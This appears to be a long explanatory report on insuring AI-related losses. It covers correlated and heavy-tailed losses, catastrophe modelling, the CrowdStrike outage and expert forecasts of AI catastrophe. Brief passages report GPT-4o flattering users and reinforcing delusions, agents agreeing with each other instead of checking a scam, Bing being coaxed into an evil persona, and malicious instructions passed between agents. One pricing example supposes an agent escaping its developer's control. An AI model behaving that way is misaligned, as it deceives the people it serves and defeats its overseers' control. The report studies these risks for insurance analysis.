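Xu and colleagues put ordinary claims from a million customers at $10 billion a year, so the shock adds only 5 percent, or $500 million, to the annual average. But a fund that set aside $500 million a year would take a century to save the $50 billion needed for one event, and that amount is roughly the limit of private insurers' capacity.

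### Tail dependence and copulas

Some risks, such as flood and wind damage in Florida, are almost unrelated in ordinary years but closely related in terrible ones. A river can rise without much wind, and a windy storm may bring little rain, but a severe hurricane causes both kinds of damage. Kousky and Cooke compared monthly wind and flood claims by county from 2002 to 2006 and found that the highest payments for wind often coincided with the highest for flood.

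This pattern is *upper tail dependence*. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) gives the standard definition for two losses X and Y:

the limit of P(X > *x*_r | Y > *y*_r) as *r* approaches 1,

where *x*_r is the level that X stays below with probability *r*, and *y*_r is the same for Y. In other words, if Y has an extremely bad year, how likely is X to have one too? Ordinary correlation is a poor guide to the answer because, as *Parametric insurance for extreme risks* (2023) explains, it mainly reflects the middle of the distribution.

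Hurricane Katrina in 2005 showed insurers how many types of policy can suffer large losses in the same extreme event, a pattern called tail dependence. After the New Orleans levees failed, insurers received claims for cargo, cars, floating casinos, workers' injuries and life insurance, including on types of policy that earlier disasters had barely affected. A serious fault in an AI model could similarly lead to claims on cyber policies, professional liability policies and policies that protect company directors, which usually pay for unrelated events.

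Actuaries often model correlated losses with a *copula*, a formula for how the rankings of two or more losses are related. It describes whether a bad year for one type of policy tends to be a bad year for another. Actuaries estimate the size of the losses separately. A computer draws a ranking for each type of policy from the copula, for example a 1-in-50 year for cyber and a 1-in-20 year for professional liability. It then looks up what such a year costs for each type, adds the costs, and repeats this many thousands of times.

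The choice of copula matters most in the worst years. The table shows the chance that one type of policy has a very bad year when the other does, under two common copulas set to the same overall strength of dependence (a rank correlation of one third).

| Definition of a very bad year | Independent losses | Normal copula | Gumbel copula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 10 percent | 10% | 32% | 46% |
| Worst 1 percent | 1% | 13% | 42% |
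| Worst 0.1 percent | 0.1% | 5% | 41% |

Under the normal copula, the link between losses weakens in worse years, and tail dependence is zero for any correlation below 1. Under the Gumbel copula, the link barely weakens. Kousky and Cooke also found that combining many policies can strengthen tail dependence. They simulated policies with a barely measurable pairwise correlation of about 0.02 and compared total losses for groups of 40. The worst outcomes clearly clustered together with a Gumbel copula, but they saw no such clustering with a normal copula.

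An insurer can't use AI claims data to choose between these copulas, because it has no record of the worst 1 percent of years. Common-shock models are probably more useful for AI for now. Their probabilities are also guesses, but an insurer can at least ask its customers which AI model they use and learn how many of them a given shock would hit.

### Heavy tails and failed diversification

Diversification can also fail when losses are independent but their sizes vary enormously. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, rare and very large losses make up much of the total cost. Kousky and Cooke use a working definition in which, for large *x*,

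P(loss > *x*) ≈ *k* × *x*^(−α).

The smaller the tail index α, the heavier the tail. When α is 2 or less, the variance is infinite, and when α is 1 or less, the average is infinite too. If α is 1.5 and an insurer learns that a loss has passed $10 million, the expected final cost is $30 million. If the loss passes $30 million, the expected final cost rises to $90 million.

Past averages are unreliable for such losses because one new event can outweigh decades of recorded losses. Pooling also works less well. The table shows how the spread of the average loss changes when an insurer sells 10,000 independent policies instead of one.

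| Tail | Chance of a loss twice as large | Spread of the average loss with 10,000 policies |
|---|---|---|
| Thin (finite variance) | Eventually falls quickly | 1/100 of the spread for one policy |
| α = 1.5 | 35% as likely | About 1/22 |
| α = 1 | 50% as likely | No change |
| α = 0.5 | 71% as likely | 10,000 times as large |

Trout and colleagues warn that if the tail of losses is heavy enough, each new policy adds exposure to catastrophe faster than it adds premium. In the table, this happens only when α is below 1, which is extreme. Policy limits also cut off the tail for the insurer. If it never pays more than $5 million per policy, the variance of each claim is finite, however much the customer loses. A shock that brings thousands of $5 million claims at once is a greater danger to the insurer. Losses above the limit fall mostly on customers and the people they harm.

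Limits don't fully solve the problem. Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden (2009), in *Nondiversification Traps in Catastrophe Insurance Markets*, studied insurers that face heavy-tailed but bounded losses and can lose no more than their own capital. In their model, diversification works only once the pool is very large. Before that, adding risks can make an insurer worse off, so each insurer may sensibly refuse to cover them even though the industry has enough capital to share them. The researchers call this a nondiversification trap and suggest that a central body could help insurers coordinate their way out. This remedy requires mostly independent risks, so it suits earthquakes in different countries better than thousands of businesses that use the same AI model.

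No one has enough data to estimate α for AI losses, but a heavy tail could arise as it did in Kousky and Cooke's figures for deaths in US natural disasters. Deaths per county had a very heavy tail, but deaths per resident did not. The highest death tolls came when disasters that were not unusually intense struck crowded places. Similarly, an AI fault that costs each user a modest amount could cause a very large total loss because so many users rely on a few models.

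### Where shared AI losses come from

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together hold about 80 percent of the foundation model market. Trout and colleagues estimate that Amazon, Microsoft and Google provide about 60 percent of the cloud computing on which AI agents run. Each of these companies is a *single point of failure*, a component whose breakdown can stop everything that depends on it.

These market shares make a correlation of 0.01 quite plausible. Suppose the three model providers are equally large, so two random policyholders have about a 21 percent chance of sharing one. Suppose also that one claim in twenty comes from a failure that hits all of a provider's customers, and the rest are unrelated. The average correlation between two policyholders is then about 0.01. For an insurer with 10,000 such policies, total claims would vary ten times as much as if all claims were independent, even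 though 95 percent of them are.

A provider can cause shared losses without an outage. In 2025 OpenAI deliberately made its GPT-4o model more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later because the model had begun to flatter users and reinforce their delusions. A provider may also retire a model that many businesses rely on, which changes all their risks at once. Further down the supply chain, researchers found a flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce product that could have leaked customer data through any AI agent built with it.

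Policyholders who share no supplier can still suffer losses from a common trigger. Some attacks, such as a malicious instruction that one agent passes to the next, work on many different models. Trout and colleagues report only demonstrations of such attacks, none of which caused a major loss.

#### Court rulings and the shared hiring tool

A court can also trigger claims against thousands of firms by deciding that they are liable for something they all do. Trout and colleagues note that unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring parts of the US liability insurance market close to collapse in the 1980s.

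Legal triggers can turn community-level harm into a catastrophic loss for insurers. In the previous section's example, a hiring tool wrongly rejected 10,000 applicants a year, and the employer had a 10 percent chance of paying $5 million in settlements and legal costs. If 2,000 employers face that risk, their expected cost is $1 billion a year. If their cases are independent, about 200 employers pay in an average year. About 235 pay in a 1-in-200 year, and the total is still less than $1.2 billion.

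Now suppose all 2,000 employers use the same tool. Claims were unlikely mainly because applicants couldn't discover the pattern or trace it to the software. Once one group of applicants does both and wins in court, lawyers can use the same evidence against every other employer, so claims that are rare in most years can arrive together. They could total $10 billion, although each rejected applicant still lost only $3,000.

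The insured loss would be much smaller if the applicants all sued the software supplier, as Derek Mobley did, because the supplier's policy limit would cap it. If they sued the employers instead, 2,000 policies could have to pay out, and an insurer that has never heard of the supplier might insure hundreds of the supplier's customers.

#### Interactions among agents

AI agents can cause shared losses by reacting to one another, even if each works as designed. Trout and colleagues cite research that divides these failures into poor coordination, conflict and collusion. Feedback between agents can make the failures worse. For example, automated trading programs can respond to one another's sales and cause a sudden market crash.

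The evidence so far comes from experiments and minor incidents. In one study, two agents received the same scam and each correctly recognized it as fake. They then agreed with each other instead of checking, which left them overconfident about the security of the system they were supervising. In 2023, users coaxed Microsoft's Bing chatbot into playing an evil character and posted the results online. The chatbot then found those posts in its searches, which made it easier to get it to play the character again. Neither case shows how large an insured loss could become. Trout and colleagues think no more than fifty people in the world study such failures full-time, so the lack of worse examples shouldn't reassure insurers much.

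#### Backup providers and fast repairs

According to Trout and colleagues, most developers of AI applications keep a backup model from another provider. Backups reduce correlation more than they reduce losses. In the example with three equal providers, suppose backups work for four out of five customers, each independently of the others. A provider's failure then causes 80 percent fewer claims, and the correlation between policyholders falls by about 96 percent. With 10,000 policies, the standard deviation is a little over twice what it would be for independent claims, down from ten times without backups.

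The calculation depends on the backups being separate. Two model providers may use the same cloud company, and thousands of customers who switch at once could overload the second provider. Leung and colleagues stress that backup capacity must actually be available, which a customer can check by practicing the switch. A backup also doesn't help while a faulty model keeps running and nobody notices its mistakes.

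Developers also replace large parts of AI systems every few months, so a hidden flaw has less time to cause losses than asbestos had. Trout and colleagues think this advantage is underappreciated. But each update can also send a new fault to every customer, so frequent updates help only if developers test them properly and release them in stages.

### How a catastrophe model works

To do more than exclude shared failures or keep policy limits low, an insurer needs to estimate losses from events that its own records barely contain. *Catastrophe models*, which modeling firms developed for hurricanes and earthquakes, do this in four steps:

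1. The *event set* lists possible events and gives each one a yearly probability.
2. The *exposure* data show which policyholders each event would reach.
3. The *damage* calculation estimates what each affected policyholder would lose.
4. The *policy terms* determine how much of that loss the insurer would pay.

The table applies these steps to an invented insurer with 1,000 business customers. Of these, 400 use the same AI model, and 300 of those have a working backup. An outage costs a business without a backup $50,000 an hour. The policy pays nothing for the first eight hours of an outage and has a limit of $2 million.

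| Event | Yearly chance | Businesses affected | Loss per business | Total loss | Insured loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-hour outage | 1 in 2 | 100 | $300,000 | $30 million | $0 |
| 24-hour outage | 1 in 20 | 100 | $1.2 million | $120 million | $80 million |
| Update that corrupts records | 1 in 100 | 400 | $3 million | $1.2 billion | $800 million |

Multiplying each insured loss by its probability and adding the results gives an average loss of $12 million a year. In the model, the insurer also has about a 1 percent chance each year of paying $800 million or more. Small changes in the exposure data can greatly change the estimated losses. If half of the backups turn out to run on the same cloud service as the main model, a 24-hour failure of that service would affect 250 businesses, and the insured loss would rise from $80 million to $200 million.

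Leung and colleagues explain why AI losses are harder to model than hurricane losses. A hurricane comes from outside the insured businesses, and engineers can use wind speed to estimate the damage. A fault in an AI model has no equivalent scale, and it can affect every business that uses the model at the same moment. These businesses may also be spread across the world. A reinsurer can balance hurricanes in Florida with earthquakes in Japan, but businesses in both places may use the same AI model.

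#### Estimates from scenarios

Insurers have used cloud-failure scenarios for years. In *Cloud Down* (2018), Lloyd's of London and the modeling firm AIR Worldwide estimated that losing a leading cloud provider for three to six days would cost US businesses about $7 billion to $15 billion, of which insurers would pay $1.5 billion to $2.8 billion. In 2023, Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies estimated that a major cyberattack on payment systems could cost the world economy $3.5 trillion in lost output over five years. Insurance would not cover most of that loss.

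Trout and colleagues sketch an AI disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage that could reduce US output by several trillion dollars over five years. Most of the loss would come from insurers withdrawing cover, businesses halting AI adoption and investors pulling out in response. The estimate is a useful warning about indirect costs, but it doesn't include a yearly probability or a breakdown by type of policy. An insurer therefore couldn't use it to calculate an average yearly loss or decide how much reinsurance to buy.

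In 2026, Trout and colleagues urged modeling firms to start developing formal AI scenarios, which a UK parliamentary committee had also called for. They want each scenario to define the event precisely, estimate the largest probable loss and the losses expected once in 100 or 250 years, and explain how the damage would spread. They also want insurers to track how many agents depend on the same models, cloud services and software tools. Until insurers have that information, the exposure step of any AI catastrophe model will be largely guesswork.

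### The CrowdStrike outage

On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Microsoft Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million machines had crashed, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Airlines canceled thousands of flights. Delta put its loss at $500 million, a figure that Xu and colleagues list as disputed.

Parametrix, a cloud-monitoring company, estimated that the outage cost Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. It expected insurance to cover only 10 to 20 percent of that, or about $0.5 billion to $1.1 billion. CyberCube put the worldwide insured loss at $0.4 billion to $1.5 billion. The insured share is even smaller if total US losses reached the tens of billions that Trout and colleagues cite.

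Insurers paid relatively little, largely because of their policy terms. Many cyber policies pay for lost business only after a waiting period, often eight to twelve hours, and some offered little or no cover for a supplier's accidental failure. Large companies also had high deductibles. An insurer that judged the danger by its own claims would therefore greatly underestimate the damage. A competitor that sold cover with shorter waiting periods and higher limits would have paid much more for the same event.

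Snape reports in *Cyber insurers warn AI risks outpacing market pricing* that insurance executives often describe the CrowdStrike outage as a near miss. "We haven't had our (Hurricane) Katrina event," Bob Parisi of Munich Re told Snape. CrowdStrike's mistake was also unusually easy to notice, because the machines stopped working. An AI agent could enter plausible but wrong figures for weeks before anyone noticed, and its users would then have to find and correct every wrong entry.

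### Flaws in widely used software

Attackers can also cause shared losses by exploiting one flaw in software that thousands of businesses use. The damage then depends on how many businesses install the fix before attackers reach them. Insurance Journal's *The AI Boom* (2026), an opinion article, argues that AI gives businesses less time to protect themselves because it can find and exploit flaws faster than organizations can repair them. The same ability can help defenders. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic restricted access at first, which gave defenders a chance to repair their systems before a wider release.

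A simple calculation shows how much the speed of attackers and defenders matters. Suppose an insurer covers 100,000 websites, and a newly discovered software flaw affects 70,000 of them. The developers release a fix at once. Each day, attackers break into 1 percent of the sites that are still vulnerable, and then the owners of half the remaining vulnerable sites install the fix. Each successful attack costs $50,000.

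| Sites attacked per day | Sites fixed per day | Successful attacks | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 1,400 | $70 million |
| 1% | 10% | 6,400 | $320 million |
| 5% | 50% | 6,700 | $330 million |

In this example, faster attackers and slower repairs each raise the cost nearly fivefold. An insurer can't control how quickly attackers work, but it can warn customers as soon as a fix is available and check whether they have installed it.

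## Pricing a catastrophe that has not happened

An insurer can price an event that has never caused a loss by tracing how it might happen, studying near misses and asking experts how likely each step is. The result is usually a range of probabilities, and the top of the range largely determines the price.

### Estimating a probability from causes

Nuclear engineers developed a method for assessing the risk of accidents too rare to count. In a *probabilistic risk assessment*, they list the faults that could start an accident and estimate the chance that each safeguard then fails. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) values the method partly because it can identify accidents that nobody has seen.

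Suppose an AI agent helps to run a regional power grid, and the grid operator wants $1 billion of cover against a blackout that would use up the whole limit. The agent issues a dangerous command about once in ten years. An automatic check misses one dangerous command in 100, and the engineers on duty miss one in ten of those that get past the check. The yearly chance of a blackout is

1/10 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1 in 10,000.

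This assumes that the check works independently of the agent. If both run on the same AI model, the check may miss every dangerous command, and the chance rises to 1 in 100. An insurer that is 90 percent confident in the check has an expected loss of

$1 billion × (0.9 × 1/10,000 + 0.1 × 1/100) = $1.09 million a year.

About 92 percent of this expected loss comes from the pessimistic view, although the insurer thinks that view is probably wrong. The optimistic view alone would give an expected loss of only $100,000. Lowering the optimistic estimate of the chance to 1 in 100,000 would reduce the combined expected loss by only 7 percent, whereas cutting the weight on the pessimistic view from 10 to 5 percent would nearly halve it. The insurer should therefore spend its effort on testing the check.

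The NRC gives a similar example of a reactor whose accident rate is probably between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000 a year. The median estimate is 1 in 100,000, but the average is 2.7 times as high, which puts it above about three quarters of the possible values.

### Learning from near misses

In the grid example, a near miss is a dangerous command that gets past the check before an engineer stops it. The table shows how the insurer should revise its estimate after different experiences.

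| Experience | Weight on the pessimistic view | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 10% | $1.09 million |
| 10 years without a blackout | 9.1% | $1.00 million |
| 100 years without a blackout | 3.9% | $0.49 million |
| 10 years without a blackout or near miss | 3.8% | $0.47 million |
| A near miss in the first year | 92% | $9.2 million |

Ten years without a near miss are about as informative as a century without a blackout. A single near miss raises the expected loss more than eightfold, as much as a blackout would, but costs the insurer nothing. The insurer only learns of a near miss if the operator reports it, and an operator that expects its premium to rise sharply has a strong reason not to.

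Nuclear regulators count near misses in a similar way. *Status Report on Changes in the Probability of a Core Damage Accident* (Taylor, 1992) describes how NRC staff estimate the chance that each incident would have damaged the reactor core. They add up these chances for each year and divide by the number of *reactor-years* (one reactor operating for one year). A fire at the Browns Ferry plant accounted for 93 percent of the total for 1975. Regulators can use this method to estimate an accident rate without waiting for accidents, but the rate's accuracy depends on the estimate for each incident.

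### Scenarios and expert judgment

A list of causes is never complete, and every omission makes the estimated risk too low. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to find more of the missing events. One team would write detailed stories of AI disasters, and a separate team of underwriters would estimate how likely and how costly each one is. The teams would repeat the exercise regularly.

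Their model is an exercise in the US government's terrorism insurance program, in which insurers were asked what they would pay if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium across part of Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. The scenario specifies the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction, so an insurer can look up which of its customers are in the affected area. The exercise covers the size of the losses but not the chance of an attack. Xu and colleagues make a similar distinction for AI agents, using outside loss records to check how much an incident might cost but not how often it happens.

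Carpenter and colleagues want underwriters to estimate both figures, but neither means much until someone can describe the event. A detailed scenario can also lower an estimate, because it replaces a vague fear with a chain of steps that all have to happen. Even with many scenarios, the price leaves out events that nobody has imagined.

Experts may also have reasons to skew their answers. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) suggests a survey method called the Bayesian Truth Serum for setting the fees that AI developers would pay into a government insurance scheme. Each expert gives an estimate and predicts how the others will answer. An answer earns a bonus if it turns out to be more common than the group predicted. For example, if the experts expect 10 percent of the panel to answer "1 in 100" and 20 percent do, those who gave that answer earn a bonus.

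The method relies on people who hold a view tending to think it is more common than other people do. Each person then does best by answering honestly, provided enough of the others do too. Developers would still want low fees, so Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own estimate when setting its fee. The method may reveal what experts believe, but it can't correct a mistake they all share.

### Charging for uncertainty

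An insurer that distrusts its estimate can charge more by giving the pessimistic view extra weight. In the grid example, raising that weight from 10 to 20 percent increases the expected loss from $1.09 million to $2.08 million. Treating the pessimistic view as certain would increase it to $10 million.

How much this uncertainty affects the price depends on the cost of capital. If capital costs 10 percent a year, an insurer that holds almost $1 billion for this policy alone has to charge about $100 million for it, so an extra million for uncertainty hardly changes the price. A reinsurer that spreads the same capital over 100 unrelated risks charges only about $1 million for it, so the estimated probability accounts for about half of its price.

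### Four earlier catastrophes

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines how well insurers priced the risk of cyberattacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism. Its main measure is the *loss ratio*, or claims as a share of premiums. Insurers typically aim for 40 to 60 percent, and Trout treats a ratio above 90 percent as a sign that the price was too low or claims were unexpectedly high.

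In 2017, the WannaCry cyberattack cost insurers about $60 million and NotPetya cost them about $3 billion, yet the loss ratio for cyber insurance that year was only 32.4 percent. The ratio rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, which Trout attributes to attackers exploiting the pandemic and the sudden move to remote work. Trout concludes that insurers have priced large cyber incidents fairly well overall, but acknowledges that exclusions and low limits for catastrophes helped. No attack on record has reached the scale of the worst scenarios, one of which would cost the US economy $1.1 trillion over five years, so past profits can't show whether premiums are high enough to cover such an attack.

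Life insurers, which had modeled pandemics and held capital against them, coped fairly well with COVID-19. Insurers that covered lost business income had not expected long lockdowns. Many thought their policies excluded pandemics, but some courts disagreed.

A pool of American insurers has covered nuclear plants since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which also limited the plants' liability. The pool's inspectors rate each site, and their ratings broadly agree with the regulator's reports and an industry safety index. The business has been profitable, and the insurers now pass less of the risk to reinsurers. But after inflation, their maximum coverage is only slightly higher than in 1957.

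Before September 11, 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism cover in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion. Afterwards, Chicago's O'Hare Airport paid more than 275 times as much for each dollar of cover.

Trout concludes that insurers price risks competently once they recognize them, even with little data, and fail badly with risks they haven't considered. The pandemic supports this well, since life insurers and business insurers faced the same virus with very different results. Terrorism supports it less well, because earlier attacks had caused losses of hundreds of millions of dollars, so insurers knew about the risk and still didn't charge for it. Even if insurers recognize that AI could cause a disaster, then, they may not price that risk.

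### What nuclear premiums reveal about accident rates

Trout also argues that nuclear insurers judged the risk of an accident better than the government did. The evidence is a 1981 study that inferred from premiums a rate of about one serious accident in 400 reactor-years. The government's 1975 *Reactor Safety Study* had put the chance of a core melting at 1 in 20,000.

However, the 1981 study used premiums from that year, so insurers could have taken the March 1979 Three Mile Island accident into account when they set them. The study also estimated how often insurers expected to pay a very large claim, not how often a core is damaged. Its results ranged from 1 in 64 to about 1 in 2,200, depending on the type of policy and how the calculation treated refunds and extra premiums after a loss.

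Earlier premiums imply a lower rate. *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island* (Wood, 1981) discusses a 1973 calculation by Herbert Denenberg, a former insurance commissioner of Pennsylvania. For the highest layer of cover, insurers charged $1,000 per $1 million. Expenses took 42 percent, which left $580 for claims and implied a chance of about 1 in 1,700 of a loss reaching that layer. For a loss of $25 million, the size of the Three Mile Island damage settlement, the same method gives about 1 in 1,060.

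The accident happened after about 500 reactor-years, so the insurers seem to have underestimated the risk by a factor of two. Wood concludes that they were much closer than the *Reactor Safety Study*, which implied a chance of 1 in 33,000 for a loss of that size.

No insurer stated these probabilities, and the calculation behind them assumes that insurers made only normal profits and charged nothing extra for taking a risk. Wood reports that the manager of the nuclear pools said no company would tie up its money for less than $1,000 per $1 million of cover. That was the price of the highest layer, so 1 in 1,700 may reflect the minimum return insurers wanted on their capital more than any estimate of reactor risk.

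Even if the premiums reflected the insurers' beliefs, one accident would be a weak test of those beliefs. In the table, Three Mile Island counts as the kind of accident each rate describes.

| Assumed rate per reactor-year | Chance of at least one accident in 500 reactor-years | Average number in 3,840 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 400 | 71% | 9.6 |
| 1 in 1,060 | 38% | 3.6 |
| 1 in 1,700 | 25% | 2.3 |
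| 1 in 20,000 | 2.5% | 0.2 |

The accident made the government's figure look doubtful, but it doesn't show which of the other three is most accurate. The longer record makes the government's figure look more plausible. The NRC counts one core damage accident in about 3,840 reactor-years at US plants of the usual type. It estimates a rate of 3 in 10,000 per reactor-year, with a likely range from 1 in 100,000 to 8 in 10,000. The government's 1 in 20,000 falls inside that range, and 1 in 400 is three times its upper end.

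The longer record isn't a fair test of the 1970s premiums either, because plants became safer after Three Mile Island. Trout cites Taylor's 1992 report to the NRC's chairman as evidence that the insurers were right. But Taylor tracks near misses, doesn't examine premiums, and warns that the absolute accident rate is very uncertain. The insurers had more reason to worry about an accident in the 1970s than the *Reactor Safety Study* suggested, but we can't tell from one accident whether they had the rate right to within a factor of ten.

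### Forecasts of an AI catastrophe

Tests of dangerous capabilities are the closest thing to engineering evidence about AI disasters. In a RAND exercise published in 2024, which Carpenter and colleagues discuss, researchers played terrorists planning a biological attack, and access to a language model made little difference to their plans. Models have advanced a great deal since. Trout and colleagues point to the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview and report that experts fear future models will gain dangerous abilities in fields such as synthetic biology.

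A capability test gives an insurer only one of the numbers it needs. Suppose a model gives 1,000 more people the ability to carry out a devastating attack. If one in 100,000 of them tries each year and defenses stop nine attempts out of ten, the yearly chance of a disaster is 1 in 1,000. Testers can study in a laboratory how many people gain the ability, but the share who would try is a guess about human behavior. A tenfold error in that guess makes the estimated chance of a disaster wrong by a factor of ten.

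Forecasters try to estimate the overall chance of a catastrophe directly. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 AI experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of risk. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. On average, the experts estimated a 21.5 percent chance that AI with dangerous capabilities would cause one within five years if companies and governments took no further precautions. They put the chance at 10 percent or more for 18 of the 24 risks.

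If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 would be 85 percent or more. The categories overlap, so the percentages can't be combined this way, but the result suggests that some answers are too high. The definition of catastrophe also includes harms that no policy would cover, such as the collapse of democratic norms. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies.

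Other surveys ask about human extinction. Saeri and colleagues cite a 2022 forecasting tournament in which AI experts gave a median chance of about 3 percent that AI would cause extinction this century. The tournament's superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, gave a median of 0.38 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median of 5 percent and an average of 16.2 percent for extinction or similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. The average was about 50 percent among the audience at the paper's event, a Harvard event that attracted people already interested in the subject.

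Prominent individuals disagree even more. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio as putting the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 20 percent and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as putting it at 10 to 25 percent. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of the chance of extinction as 50 percent and that of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, as above 95 percent.

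The next table compares the surveys by spreading each forecast evenly over its period and applying the yearly chance to $1 billion of cover. It assumes that the researchers in the 2023 survey were thinking of the period to 2100. Insurance couldn't pay after extinction, so the extinction rows only illustrate how much the choice of forecast matters.

| Forecast | Chance over the period | Yearly chance | Expected loss per year |
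|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 1 in 20,000 | $49,000 |
| AI experts in the same tournament | 3% | 1 in 2,600 | $390,000 |
| AI researchers in 2023, median | 5% | 1 in 1,500 | $670,000 |
| AI researchers in 2023, average | 16.2% | 1 in 440 | $2.3 million |
| Saeri and colleagues, catastrophe within five years | 21.5% | 1 in 21 | $47 million |

The highest price is almost 1,000 times the lowest. Much of the gap exists because a million deaths is far more likely than extinction. But the two groups in the tournament differed by a factor of eight on the same question. An insurer that gave the top and bottom rows equal weight would calculate an expected loss of about $24 million, and less than $25,000 of it would come from the superforecasters' view.

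Timing also makes pricing difficult, because insurers usually sell one-year policies and need to know the chance of a disaster next year. A 5 percent chance spread over 77 years costs $670,000 a year, but if the danger falls within a single five-year period, it costs about $10 million a year during that period and nothing otherwise. Expert estimates of when such a period might begin keep changing. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that between two surveys a year apart, experts' median date for high-level machine intelligence (machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) moved 13 years closer, to 2047.

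These forecasts are too unreliable to set a premium, but they suggest that an insurer shouldn't treat the chance of an AI catastrophe as negligible. Even the superforecasters' estimate of the chance of extinction is high enough to matter for losses of this size.

### Losses that liability premiums leave out

A company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose an AI developer has $10 billion in assets and a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the developer can lose only $10 billion, so it has little reason to buy liability cover above that amount. A policy with a $10 billion limit has an expected loss of $10 million a year, so its price doesn't reflect the other $90 million of expected harm.

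The price therefore stays the same if the possible harm doubles to $200 billion or halves to $50 billion. A safeguard that halves the chance of the disaster would prevent $50 million of expected harm a year but cut the expected loss on the policy by only $5 million. Victims, their insurers and taxpayers bear the rest of the loss. Those insurers may charge for that risk, but the developer doesn't pay their premiums.

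Human extinction is the extreme case of this problem. Nobody would be left to make or pay a claim, so the chance of extinction adds nothing to any premium. Trout points out that governments couldn't pay either, which means a government guarantee wouldn't solve the problem.

Insurers can still price smaller disasters with the same causes. Suppose there is a 1 in 500 chance each year that an AI agent escapes its developer's control and causes $5 billion of damage to computer networks. The expected loss is $10 million a year. A developer that keeps better control of its agents could get a lower premium, and the same precautions might also make extinction less likely. But the developer wouldn't get a lower premium for a safeguard that only stops a $5 billion disaster from becoming a much larger one. Trout also doubts that every extreme risk has a smaller disaster with the same causes, and raises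 this as an objection to the legal scholar Gabriel Weil's proposal for punitive damages in such cases.

### Weitzman's argument about unbounded losses

In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman argued that a small chance of an unlimited loss can outweigh everything else in a cost-benefit analysis. He was writing about climate change, but the argument applies to any catastrophe whose worst outcomes are poorly understood.

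The first concerns learning from limited data. Even if outcomes follow a bell curve, nobody knows exactly how wide the curve is. Averaging over the possible widths produces a heavy-tailed distribution, because the widest curves contribute most of the extreme outcomes. The pessimistic view dominated the grid example for the same reason.

Second, an extra dollar matters more to people who have less. In a common economic model, its value is proportional to 1 ÷ *c*², where *c* is the share of normal consumption that people have left. The chances in this table are invented.

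| Consumption left | Chance | Value of an extra dollar | Chance × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 1 in 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 1/100 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 |
| 1/1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 million | 100 |

The outcome in each row is a tenth as likely as the one before but counts ten times as much, so each row adds the same amount to the total. If the rows continue forever, the total is infinite, and society should give up almost everything it has now to secure one more dollar in the catastrophe. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem.

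William Nordhaus replied that the result holds only if the tail is heavy enough and the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. If either assumption fails, the total can be finite. Robert Pindyck objected to the second assumption and added that society faces several possible catastrophes and can't spend nearly all its income on preventing each one.

Weitzman accepted that some limit was necessary, but pointed out that the answer then depends heavily on where one sets the limit. Stopping after the second row of the table gives a total of 11, and stopping after the third gives 111. The replies are convincing against an infinite price, but they don't make the finite one any easier to find, since nobody has data on outcomes that extreme.

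A policy limit spares the insurer this problem, but Weitzman's difficulty remains for whoever has to bear the losses above the limit.

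## What insurers now cover, exclude and leave unclear

At the end of 2026, most insurance against AI losses comes from policies that neither mention nor exclude AI. Trout and colleagues estimate that this *silent cover* accounted for more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents as of March 2026. Insurers are starting to replace it. Some offer *affirmative cover*, which names AI losses and includes a price for them, but many more have prepared to exclude AI from the policies businesses already hold.

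### Silent cover and the precedent of NotPetya

Insurers learned from NotPetya how expensive silent cover can be. The malware spread from Ukraine in June 2017 and wiped computers around the world. The drugmaker Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under property policies that didn't exclude cyberattacks. Western governments blamed the Russian military, so Merck's insurers relied on an exclusion for warlike acts. New Jersey courts rejected that argument, and the remaining insurers settled in January 2024. Lloyd's of London had already required insurers in its market to make clear by 2020 whether their property reinsurance contracts covered or excluded cyber losses, according to Leung and colleagues.

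AI is harder to separate from a policy's other risks. Leung and colleagues point out that it can be the cause of a loss, the tool someone used, the product that failed or part of the background. If a lawyer files a brief citing cases that a chatbot invented, the client's claim looks like ordinary negligence, and a standard professional liability policy may well pay. If a thief uses a cloned voice to persuade an employee to transfer money, the company may have to argue that its crime policy covers a payment its own employee made.

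Silent cover can be good for policyholders and claimants because it often pays, but the insurer has collected no premium for the risk and can't tell how much of it there is. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re, quoted by CSIS, wrote in February 2026 that general liability insurers don't model, underwrite or price AI risks. Trout and colleagues add that AI claims are scattered across cyber, professional and other policies, so no team learns from them.

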